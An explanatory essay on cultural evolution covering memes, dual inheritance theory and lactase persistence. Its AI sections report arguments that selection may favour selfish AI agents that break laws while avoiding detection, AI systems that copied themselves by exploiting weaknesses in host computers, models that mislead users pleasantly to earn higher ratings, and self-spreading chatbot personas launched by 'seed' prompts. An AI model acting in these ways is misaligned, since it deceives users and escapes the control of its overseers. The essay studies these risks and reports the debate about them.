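# Cultural evolution and the spread of ideas and norms in societies that use AI

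## What it means for culture to evolve

Cultural evolution is the theory that ideas, skills, norms and artefacts change over time through an evolutionary process that runs alongside genetic evolution and interacts with it. Some versions of a language, a boat-building method or a marriage rule spread, and others disappear. Anthropologists, biologists, psychologists and linguists study these changes, often with tools that biologists first developed to study genes. They disagree about how ideas spread. Some think ideas are copied much as genes are, others that people are selective about what they learn and from whom, and others that each learner reconstructs an idea from partial evidence. Critics doubt that Darwinian theory helps explain culture at all. The dispute now has practical importance because AI systems write, teach and recommend on a large scale, and each view suggests a different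 effect on their users' culture.

### Culture and how it changes

The ecologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd define culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that people acquire "from other members of their species" through teaching, imitation and other social learning. Social learning is any learning influenced by other individuals or their products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) describes this definition as fairly typical of the field. The definition places culture in individuals. The ability to make a Cornish pasty is a piece of culture, while "Cornish culture" is shorthand for what a great many people in Cornwall know and do.

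Richerson and Boyd describe information as a kind of mental state but allow that artefacts store some of it, so their definition leaves unclear whether a recipe card is culture. For AI, information stored in artefacts has to count, because language models learn from writing and have no direct access to minds. The definition also limits culture to what people learn from their own species, which would rule out anything a person learned from a machine. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine culture* (2023), replace the reference to species with "other individuals". With that change, culture is information that affects behaviour and that someone acquires from others, human or not.

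In one town, some cooks finish lentil soup with lemon, some with vinegar and some with nothing. These versions are cultural variants, and evolutionists call the differences among them variation. Transmission happens when a son watches his father cook the soup, or a neighbour asks for the recipe. If people who try the lemon version keep making it, and guests ask for it more often than for the others, lemon's share of the town's soups goes up. This is cultural selection, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Shares can also change by chance, which biologists call drift, as when the only two cooks who use vinegar move away.

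Selection can act on how long people keep a cultural variant as well as on how readily they adopt it, as in a model by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Home cooks, for example, learn dozens of recipes and make most of them once or twice, while the few they keep making account for most dinners. Selection also doesn't always involve a choice. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) gives the example of Polynesian voyagers searching for uninhabited islands. Crews with better boats or better navigation would more often have survived to teach what they knew, regardless of which boats people preferred.

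### Genes and culture compared

People inherit their genes from two parents at conception, but they acquire culture throughout life and from almost anyone. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, sets out the standard terms: transmission is vertical from parents, oblique from other members of the older generation, and horizontal from peers. A soup recipe, for example, might come from a father (vertical), a cookery teacher (oblique) or a flatmate (horizontal). The route affects how quickly culture changes. Traditions learned from parents can be very stable, while those learned from peers can change quickly. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* draws the same contrast for other species.

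How much people learn through each route depends on the society. In *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) observed 59 children aged 3 to 18 for two hours each in two groups in southern Ethiopia, and recorded 341 events in which a child learned something. Children of the Nyangatom, herders with a strict hierarchy of generations, learned more from parents and other adults. Children of the Koygu, who regard themselves as hunters and give the young considerable freedom, learned more from other children. Two hours is a small sample of each childhood. When adults did pass something on, the child had usually started the exchange, which cannot happen in genetic inheritance.

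Biological inheritance also runs only from parent to offspring, whereas cultural influence often runs both ways. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* describes two people who send a theory back and forth, each revising it in response to the other's comments. Their versions influence each other a lot, but neither is the other's parent, so it makes no sense to count either one's descendants. The same is largely true when a person revises a draft with a chatbot.

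Culture should evolve faster than bodies do, because a new gene spreads only through births, while a new recipe can spread through a town in a week. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested this by comparing 573 rates of change in archaeological objects (such as the length of projectile points and the thickness of pots) with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Both kinds of rate look faster when measured over shorter intervals. After adjusting for this, objects and bodies both change by about 1% over a month. Over a year, objects change by 2.2% and bodies by 1.4%, and over a thousand years, objects change by about 42% and bodies by about 6%.

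A later study seems to contradict this, but the two findings are broadly compatible. In 2020 Ben Lambert of Imperial College London and colleagues found that pop songs, novels, clinical papers and cars had changed no faster than animal populations. They attribute this to "some constraining force" that keeps most of modern culture roughly where it is, the magazine *Cosmos* reported in *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*. But their animals included Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth, which biologists had watched for decades because they hoped to see evolution happen, *Scientific American* noted. Culture changes faster than the typical animal population over centuries, but over a few decades the fastest-changing animals can keep up with it.

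A subtler difference is that cultural traits can blend. A child either inherits a parent's version of a gene or does not, but a cook who has tasted several neighbours' soups may settle on a middling amount of lemon. Such averaging quickly reduces variation. Suppose each learner takes the mean of *n* randomly chosen demonstrators (the people from whom someone learns). The variance in the next generation is then the present variance *V* divided by *n*. With two demonstrators it halves every generation, and after ten generations less than a thousandth remains, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. A culture that blends therefore needs a steady supply of novelty to stay varied, which cooks provide by making mistakes and trying things out. If this adds a variance *e* in each generation, the variance settles where *V* = *V*/*n* + *e*, which for two demonstrators is 2*e*. Averaging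 also cancels out individual slips, as Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) point out in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, so a dish can stay recognisable for generations in a town where nobody copies it exactly.

The source of novelty also differs. Mutations occur without regard to what the organism needs, but a cook may halve the salt in a soup because a guest has high blood pressure. In an example from Claidière and colleagues, an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to taste from the first attempt. Fishermen imagine what a hook will do before they make it. Richerson and colleagues argue that because such changes are better than random, culture can tolerate a much higher rate of change than genes could. Deliberate changes also make variation and selection hard to tell apart, because a cook who considers five changes and makes one has done most of the selecting before making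 the soup.

### From Darwin to the first models

Linguists were describing languages as branching like species before Darwin published anything on the subject. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin went further, arguing that words compete and that the survival of favoured words literally "is natural selection". New words keep appearing, but human memory is limited, so some words die out. Darwin quoted the philologist Max Müller, who said that "the better, the shorter, the easier forms" are always gaining the upper hand, and added that novelty also helps because people like slight changes.

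Most nineteenth-century writers on social evolution, including Herbert Spencer, held that all societies advance through the same stages. The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan listed seven, three of savagery, three of barbarism and then civilization, and placed his own society in the last. Modern theorists reject this scheme because it misreads evolution. Lineages branch, variants spread when they do well in local conditions, and the process has no set destination. Darwin had made a similar point about languages in the same passage, saying that the most symmetrical and complex ought not to rank above irregular ones. Mesoudi writes that the misreading, together with the association with eugenics, helped to put evolution out of favour in the social sciences of the early twentieth century.

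The study of cultural evolution revived during a dispute over whether genes determine intelligence. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) recounts how public claims that they do led two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, to model culture mathematically. They published two models in 1973. In the first, a person's trait depends partly on a parent and partly on the wider group, and the balance between the two determines how varied the population is. The second added genes, and was used to work out how similar parents, children and siblings should be when both genes and learning run in families. It posed a problem for the claims about intelligence, because it implied that family resemblance alone cannot show that genes are responsible.

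Boyd and Richerson came to the subject from anthropology and the study of social evolution, and began publishing models in 1978. Their 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, added psychology to the mathematical models. The book gave central roles to guided variation, in which people improve on what they have learned and pass on the improved version, and to biased transmission, in which learners favour some variants, or some people to learn from, over others.

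### Four meanings of "Darwinian"

Much of the argument over whether culture is Darwinian is about what calling it Darwinian implies. Claidière and colleagues distinguish four explanatory frames, and each one after the first is a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Frame | What has to hold | In the case of the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Populational | Culture consists of many fairly independent items of different types, whose frequencies can change | One can count the lemon and vinegar soups in the town |
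| Evolutionary | Earlier frequencies largely explain later ones | This year's count depends on last year's |
| Selectional | Items reproduce, with variation, heredity and differences in success | Lemon soups lead to more lemon soups than vinegar soups do to vinegar soups |
| Replicative | Heredity works by copying | Each lemon soup follows a copy of an earlier recipe |

In 1976 Richard Dawkins introduced the meme as a cultural counterpart of the gene, and his view that ideas are replicators requires the last and most demanding frame. Researchers who treat culture as a second system of inheritance, with its own learning biases and with culture and genes influencing each other, have mostly modelled it in the selectional frame. Claidière and colleagues hold that learners rebuild ideas and tend to move them towards certain forms, called cultural attractors. Their view is evolutionary, with selection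 as one special case. Critics such as Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin deny that culture has any counterpart of reproduction or natural selection, and explain cultural change by power relations and the histories of particular groups.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places most current research in the populational frame, while Claidière and colleagues place it in the selectional frame. Both can be right, since the frames are nested. But the choice of frame affects predictions, as Claidière and colleagues show with the word "data", which English speakers pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". In their example, which uses invented rates, each "dar-ta" leads on average to five more utterances of "dar-ta" and four of "day-ta", because "day-ta" fits English sound habits better. Each "day-ta" leads to five more of "day-ta" and only a tenth of a "dar-ta". Both forms reproduce themselves at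 the same rate, so a model that counted only like producing like would predict no change. Yet "day-ta" starts at one utterance in a thousand and levels off at 86% within forty steps. "Dar-ta" becomes less common even though it prompts more speech in total (nine utterances against 5.1), because nearly half of the utterances it prompts are "day-ta". Biologists can usually ignore this kind of conversion because genes mutate so rarely, but researchers studying culture need evidence in each case to know whether they can ignore it.

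### Machines as participants

Two kinds of AI system now take part in cultural evolution on a large scale. A language model is a network with a vast number of adjustable values. In the first stage of training, a program feeds it passages from an enormous body of text and adjusts the values so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The trained network can continate almost any text plausibly, but this doesn't ensure that it answers questions well, so developers train it further. People rate or compare its answers, and developers use these judgments to adjust the values so that the model gives more of the kind of answer people preferred. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers instead. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the raters to teachers who pick the best of a student's attempts, and warn that the ratings can instil unintended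 habits.

A recommender system ranks existing items, such as songs, videos, news and people to follow, and so determines what each user sees first. Some systems rank items by their content, so someone who has bought running shoes sees running socks. Others look for users with overlapping histories. If two people like the same films and music, the system recommends a book that one enjoyed to the other. Platforms commonly tune the ranking to keep people engaged, because engagement earns them money.

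Brinkmann and colleagues describe the effects of such systems as machine culture, meaning culture that machines generate or mediate. They argue that machines now contribute to variation, transmission and selection. The best-measured case of variation is still the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that no strong player would have expected. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a one in 10,000 chance of making the most famous of them. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The quality of professional play had barely changed since 1950, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo appeared. Players improved partly by imitating the program, but they also built on its moves to invent ones that neither earlier humans nor the program had made.

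Chatbots are the clearest example of transmission. A cook can ask one for a lentil soup recipe, mention that she has no lemon, and get a version with vinegar. A book could have given her only the original recipe. The exchange also shows that the three headings overlap, because the chatbot passed on a variant and altered it in the same reply. Chatbots may also pass on assumptions the user didn't ask for, since models absorb them from their training text, such as that nurses are women. Models also work poorly in languages with little written text.

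The feed on a social network is an everyday example of selection. When X was still called Twitter, its suggestions of accounts to follow disproportionately benefited users who were already the most popular. A person who copies the famous does something similar, but the feed does it for everyone at once. It is hard to establish how much of the outcome is due to the algorithm, because users' choices train the ranking that then shapes their choices. Brinkmann and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, and they present their wider predictions as tentative conjectures.

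Mesoudi asks whether AI might be a third form of evolution, alongside genetic and cultural evolution. The machine culture framework doesn't require a third form, because machines are cultural products and people select among them. Customers choose one chatbot over another because it is cheaper or more helpful, and raters reward some answers over others. Brinkmann and colleagues expect some of this selection to favour machines that please people, including by telling them stories they already find easy to believe.

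## The view that ideas are replicators

A story that people find easy to believe can spread widely without doing them any good, and this possibility is central to the view that ideas are replicators. In *Memes*, the closing chapter of the first edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) complained that biologists always looked for a custom's benefit to the people who kept it or to their genes. He proposed that a custom may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

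### How a replicator succeeds

A replicator is anything that gives rise to copies, where differences between the copies affect how many more are made from each. Dawkins named three qualities that make a replicator successful: longevity (how long a copy lasts), fecundity (how many copies it leads to) and fidelity (how closely those copies resemble it). He thought the longevity of any single copy mattered least. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would die with him, but he expected the tune to survive for centuries in other people's heads and in songbooks. Genes compete with rival versions for the same place on a chromosome, but memes have no such places, so Dawkins supposed that they compete for people's time and attention.

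Selection achieves little without copying. *Darwinism Extended* (Buskes, 2013) gives the example of the solar system, where gravity long ago removed any body whose speed did not match its distance from the sun. The remaining planets have stable orbits, but they do not reproduce, so nothing more complex could develop from them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked who benefits from an evolved trait. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *Gene and Meme*, answers that replicators do. In her account, a second kind of evolution began once our ancestors could imitate one another accurately enough. In it, the ideas that people copy most become the most common, regardless of their other effects. She calls these ideas, or memes, selfish only in this sense. Selfish genes have produced many cooperative animals, and an idea that spreads this way may also be generous.

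### A chain letter in numbers

Suppose a letter promises good luck to anyone who sends out ten copies, and 12% of recipients do so. Each letter leads on average to 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 new ones, so after twenty rounds there are about 38 times as many. If careless copying drops the instruction to send more from a fifth of the copies, each letter produces on average only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 copies that still carry it, and the chain slowly dies out. Now suppose someone adds a line about a man who broke the chain and lost his job, and alarmed readers comply 15% of the time. The average returns to 10 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the threatening version spreads in place of the original.

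The threatening letter makes the people who receive it worry more and spend more on stamps. This harm affects the letter's spread only if it changes how many people copy the letter or how well they copy it. Dawkins explained the doctrine of hell fire in the same way. He doubted that priests were clever enough to have designed it, and thought it lasted because fear made it effective.

Dawkins used celibacy as an example of an idea that could spread even though it keeps people from passing on their genes. A gene for celibacy would normally vanish within a generation. Dawkins assumed for the sake of argument, without data, that marriage would take up time priests could otherwise spend influencing the young. In that case, a norm of priestly celibacy could spread better than a norm of marriage.

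The calculation does not show that ideas control people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can describe a change of scientific theory either as a struggle among selfish memes or as scientists choosing the theory that explains more. Similarly, the 15% who post the frightening letter choose to post it.

### Units, copying and circularity

Most of culture, unlike a chain letter, has no clear beginning and end. Dawkins asked whether a symphony is one meme or whether each movement, phrase or chord is one. He answered that a meme is whatever stretch people find distinctive enough to lift out and copy. A phrase of Beethoven's Ninth qualified because a broadcasting station had taken it as its call-sign. The anthropologist Adam Kuper objected that an idea about God cannot be separated from the rest of a religion. Defenders of memes reply that the effects of a stretch of DNA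 also depend on the genes around it. That answers Kuper, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a harder objection from Rosa Cao, who holds that cultural traits mostly divide up according to the interests and abilities of the people who learn them. If so, nobody can list the memes in a culture without first studying its people, who are mere hosts in the theory.

Dawkins admitted to being "on shaky ground" about copying fidelity, because scientists reword almost every idea they pass on. He suggested that the meme of Darwin's theory is only the part that everyone who understands the theory has in common. Under this definition, almost no change to an idea would count as a copying error. The definition also doesn't deal with cases where nobody copied anything. Someone who eats a slice of Victoria sponge at a friend's house and then bakes one may use a recipe they have known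 for years. In that case, the first cake prompted the second and resembles it, but the second recipe is not a copy of the first.

Dennett offered two responses. In the first, he relaxed the definition, so that a meme is any way of doing something that recurs faithfully, by whatever process. In the second, he conceded that only some cultural traits are memes and asked whether those traits evolve differently from the rest. The second response is better, because the relaxed definition would also cover ideas that each learner rebuilds, so the theory would no longer differ from its main rival.

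Descent is also a problem for the view that ideas are replicators, because an idea, unlike a chain letter, often has no single parent. Culture is therefore unlikely to have any counterpart of Mendel's laws, which let biologists predict how a trait will pass through a family.

Another objection is that the theory is circular. If "fit" just means "likely to spread", then "the fittest ideas spread" is true by definition. The measures of success that Dawkins proposed, such as citations, shoe sales and the number of people whistling a tune, all measure spread, so they don't answer the objection. A note he added in 1989 gives an example that avoids the circularity. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins's explanation is that the hiss and the hard *k* of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who is unsure of the words picks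 up "sake" even if only one singer in twenty sings it. Anyone can measure how well a consonant carries without knowing which version became popular. The explanation also leads to a prediction, which Dawkins suggested testing by having a few people start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether it caught on.

### Why memetics faded

The theory can therefore yield definite claims, but acoustics and the way children learn songs explain most of the phrase's success. Calling the phrase a replicator adds little, and the same is true of many other ideas whose success memeticists have tried to explain. Memetics was popular with the public but never became well established among scientists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites work by Stephen Shennan as a notable exception.

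Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd then used mathematical models to remove one of the main reasons for thinking that cultural evolution needs replicators. They showed that a population can preserve a useful practice even when individuals learn it badly, provided that they tend to favour the majority's version. Even Buskes, who considers cultural evolution essentially Darwinian, thinks memetics stretches the analogy with genes too far. Dawkins had claimed less than many of his followers did. In 1989 he wrote that his purpose had been "to cut the gene down to size", and that he was not sure culture could support Darwinian evolution.

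### Machines that copy, vary and select

Digital copying is nearly perfect, so the objection that ideas are copied too inaccurately does not apply to anything that people or programs pass on as a file. Blackmore has argued that digital copying also makes a third replicator possible after genes and memes, namely information that machines copy, vary and select without people. She extends the argument for memes, in which brains evolved because they helped genes to spread, but the ideas they copy need not do so. In the same way, she argues, the information that machines copy need not benefit the people who built the machines.

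Ordinary computer viruses do not qualify as Blackmore's third replicator. They multiply, but most have no source of new variation, as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* A program called Tierra does qualify, on a small scale. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry describes how small programs in Tierra copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone choosing which survive. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites. But Tierra runs in a closed environment. On the open internet, a chatbot may reword a text and a ranking algorithm may promote it, but people still write most of the prompts and decide what to post, so the third replicator exists at most in part.

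Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the theory to AI systems themselves. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and companies and armies that hold back are at a disadvantage against their competitors. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Animals do evolve cooperation through mechanisms such as kinship and repeated favours, but Hendrycks argues that these may fail between people and machines. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that less scrupulous systems will outcompete any altruistic ones that developers build.

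Competition could make strict rules against lawbreaking rare among AI agents, even if nobody intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones, so it sometimes earns more. Other companies copy it, and eventually few agents have the stricter rule. Hendrycks presents this scenario as speculative. It also assumes that buyers reward profit and either cannot see the lawbreaking or don't mind it.

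The word "selfish" has two senses here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies it to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of people. Its examples include an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. A tool with no motives could do that. Hendrycks also predicts systems with no motivation to cooperate with humans, but evidence that AI systems have such traits would not show that they lack this motivation.

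### Breeding or ecology

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, namely variation, heredity and differences in success, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced docile animals. AI companies similarly select for obedience and helpfulness, because customers and regulators want them. Engineers also borrow features from rival systems and redesign whole systems at once, so AI lineages are tangled and change in large, deliberate jumps. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if highly capable AI systems "went feral", reproducing without human supervision.

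The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that point may be close. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They warn that even breeding may not keep AI under control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which can help it escape, whereas farmers selected cows for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't. Imperfect control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI wouldn't need great intelligence to do harm, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any.

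Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a chess program can only choose moves, while current AI agents can run code and use networks. He has a stronger point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the three scientists consider a step towards the ecosystem scenario. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents get new versions. Anyone can download and alter open-weight models, but he argues that thousands of users with different aims, like thousands of dog breeders, are unlikely to push all AI systems in one direction.

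In July 2026 the dispute turned to what current AI systems can do. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and others where they copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They add that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so testing may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always judged dogs by their behaviour too. He also argues that a language model has nothing to gain from deception, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is doubtful where developers keep the versions that users rate highly, because a model that misleads people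 pleasantly may get higher ratings than a blunt one.

Part of the disagreement is about how intelligent direction and inherited learning change the evolution of AI. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing AI systems from "Lamarckian" evolution, in which later systems inherit improvements that earlier ones learned, and from evolution in which agents themselves direct the search for improvements. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent direction makes the process less Darwinian and so less likely to produce selfish systems, while Müller and colleagues think inherited learning and deliberate redesign make it faster and so harder to contain. Both may be right, in which case the outcome depends on who directs the process. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the line between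 breeding and ecology until someone can measure when a system has crossed it. The two sides are closer on policy, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### Prompts and personas that spread

The closest chatbot equivalent of a chain letter appeared in the spring of 2025, when people began announcing on Reddit that their ChatGPT had "awakened". For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) went through hundreds of accounts by hand and found a recurring pattern. The chatbot adopted a named persona that claimed to be self-aware and talked a lot about spirals. The user and the persona then posted together, and in time the chatbot wrote most of the posts.

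Some users published "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", stored descriptions that could bring back a particular persona. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of cases led to such projects, and quotes a user who joked that people were serving as "copy and paste bots". When Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, about half worked.

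Lopez judged most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforced their users' false beliefs, though many cases seemed harmless. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of text and that the persona is more like a symptom, so a friendly persona could belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. The essay predicts that patterns that get people to post widely will do more harm than patterns that depend on a long private relationship, because the second kind needs the user to stay well. It also predicts that different routes of transmission will have distinct strains, and says it will count against strong selection if the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026. Dated predictions like this are a good answer to the charge that the theory is circular.

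A commenter on Lopez's post thought the talk of parasites left out the users' reasons. The commenter argued that if people believe they are helping a conscious being in distress, posting on its behalf is misguided kindness, and an account that ignores this belief cannot predict which texts will spread. Another reader replied that texts claiming a conscious being is in distress spread well whether or not the claim is true. Both points can be right, because the belief helps explain why people do what the texts ask, just as fear helps explain why people obey the chain letter.

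A collection of cases like this can establish that something happens and in what order, but not how common it is, because people who talk to a persona in private leave no posts to find. It also cannot establish who is at risk. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of similar people who were unaffected.

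How much copying took place in these cases is also unclear. One model, GPT-4o, started the great majority of them, and the phenomenon declined after OpenAI withdrew that model in August 2025, although the company restored it within days and new cases continued. Lopez notes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most instances. Much of the resemblance may therefore come from one model giving similar replies to similar people rather than from copying. Arbitrary details would help to distinguish the two explanations. If two seeds contain the same odd misspelling, one was probably copied from the other or both from a common source, but a shared theme such as spirals could have come directly from the model.

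## The view that culture is a second system of inheritance

Dual inheritance theory treats culture as a second system of inheritance. Whether one persona prompt descends from another matters a great deal to memeticists but less to researchers who take this approach. They need only the weaker claim that what one generation knows affects what the next one learns, reliably enough for useful changes to last. The theory grew out of the models of Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman and of Boyd and Richerson, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich later did much to extend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most sustained and respected way of applying evolutionary thinking to culture.

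### Why a second system would evolve

A population's genes can adapt to a new environment only over many generations. A person working alone can start adapting at once, but trial and error is slow and sometimes fatal, as when finding out which mushrooms are safe to eat. Learning from others is most useful when conditions change too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough that older people's knowledge still applies. On this view, natural selection would then favour brains that are good at social learning, although somebody must still check occasionally that the old knowledge holds.

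Once people have this capacity, culture can change in ways that we would not predict from genes alone. Boyd and Richerson suggested that people who have few children are more likely to reach positions, such as teacher or manager, in which others learn from them. A preference for small families could then spread even though people who hold it leave fewer descendants. This resembles Dawkins's argument about celibate priests, but it relies on a testable claim about whom people learn from.

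Culture can also change which genes natural selection favors. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking allowed our ancestors to evolve smaller teeth and guts, because cooked food needs less chewing and digesting. Critics reply that there is little evidence of controlled fire from when our ancestors' brains began to grow larger. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich expected genetic data to have a major impact on such questions (*Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, 2010).

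It is less certain that the learning abilities themselves are genetic adaptations. Mesoudi describes a debate over whether people inherit their capacity for imitation through their genes or acquire it culturally, as the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues. If Heyes is right, culture is still a system of inheritance, but genes play a smaller part in how it works.

### Milk and the genes for digesting it

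The ability to digest milk as an adult is the best-known example of genes and culture shaping each other. Babies break down lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase, and most people make much less of it after early childhood. Nearly 35% of the world's population keep making it as adults, a trait called lactase persistence, according to *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance* (2026). In Europe, the trait comes mainly from a change to a single letter of DNA near the lactase gene, and one copy of the changed version is enough to cause it.

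The variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe, and it probably gave no advantage to people without fresh milk (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009, *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*). In the traditional account, people who could digest milk were better fed and had more surviving children. As they became more common, keeping dairy herds became more worthwhile, which strengthened selection for the variant. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (Stock and Wells, 2023) emphasises the extra calories and protein in milk, and associates drinking it with greater growth.

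Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, tested this account with 6,899 animal fat residues from pottery at 554 sites and ancient DNA from nearly 1,800 people. They found that milk use was widespread in Europe from the beginning of farming, when almost nobody had the variant. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant did not become common until about 2000 BC. If milk's food value had driven selection, the variant should have spread fastest where and when people used the most milk. But a model based on milk use explained the DNA no better than one in which selection was the same everywhere.

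Data from living people also count against the traditional account. Among about 333,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, 92% of those who lack the variant mainly use cow's milk, compared with 93% of those who have it. The two groups do not differ meaningfully in mortality or number of children.

Evershed and colleagues propose that milk was dangerous mainly to people who were already starving or ill. Diarrhoea is a nuisance for a healthy adult but can kill someone who is severely malnourished. The researchers used population swings as a stand-in for famine and settlement density as one for disease. The DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density. But both measures are indirect, and populations shrink for reasons other than hunger. A model based on sunlight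 also did better than constant selection, which fits an older theory that in dark northern regions, milk helped people who were short of vitamin D absorb calcium.

Famine and disease alone don't easily explain the pattern in South Asia. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (Kerdoncuff, Marohn et al., 2025) analysed about 8,000 genomes from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Herders from the Eurasian steppe had brought the variant to the region, and in most groups the amount of steppe ancestry predicts its frequency almost perfectly, so selection isn't needed to explain it. About 45% of people in North India and Pakistan have lactase persistence, compared with 7% in South India. But among the Toda and the Gujjar, the only two herding peoples in the sample, the figure is about 90%, which is too high to be plausibly due to chance. Their neighbours probably lived through similar famines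 and diseases without strong selection for the variant. Kerdoncuff and colleagues suggest comparing how much raw and fermented milk different groups consumed, because fermentation removes much of the lactose.

Researchers also disagree about how strong the selection was and when it happened. Kerdoncuff and colleagues cite a selection coefficient of 0.018 for Europeans, which means roughly that each copy of the variant increases the number of surviving offspring by 1.8%. In the simplest model, a variant with this advantage takes about 250 generations, or 7,000 years, to rise from 1% to half the population. But *A novel expectation-maximization approach to infer general diploid selection* (2025) gives an estimate of 0.080 for Great Britain. Irving-Pease and colleagues (2024), in *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, find that the variant began to increase about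 6,000 years ago, while *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* (2024) detects selection only in the historical period, well after the Bronze Age. Irving-Pease and colleagues also find that many nearby variants started to spread earlier, so some of the selection may have acted on something other than milk digestion.

Lactase persistence is still an example of gene–culture coevolution, because the variant could hardly have helped people who had no milk. But this evidence weakens the idea of a steady loop in which more milk led to more selection, which in turn led to more milk. Culture can also make genetic change unnecessary. Most Mongolians and Central Asian herders lack lactase persistence, yet they eat a lot of dairy food, and fermentation may be what allows them to.

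### Whether culture now outpaces genes

Waring and Wood (2021) argue in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* that such substitution is now the main pattern, with culture probably driving human evolution and increasingly bypassing genetic adaptation. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Wood says that cultural evolution easily dominates genetic evolution. Their later paper in *BioScience* gives examples of culture solving a problem before genes can. Glasses and surgery correct poor eyesight, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died.

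Waring and Wood also argue that people who depend on culture come to depend on their group, because groups produce hospitals, schools and sanitation. They compare this to the transition from single cells to many-celled animals, and suggest that human societies could in the far future become "superorganisms" that evolve mainly through culture. The University of Maine acknowledges that biologists have been sceptical that any such transition is under way in humans.

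*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) bears on the first claim, though it was not written as a reply. It examined DNA from 15,836 people who lived over the past 18,000 years and found 479 places in the genome where selection had consistently made a variant more or less common. Earlier studies had found about 21 at most. Selection on traits related to immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before, plausibly because of new diets, larger populations and life among domestic animals. One variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten, rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20% over the past 4,000 years, among people who ate wheat. It may have spread because it protected against some infection.

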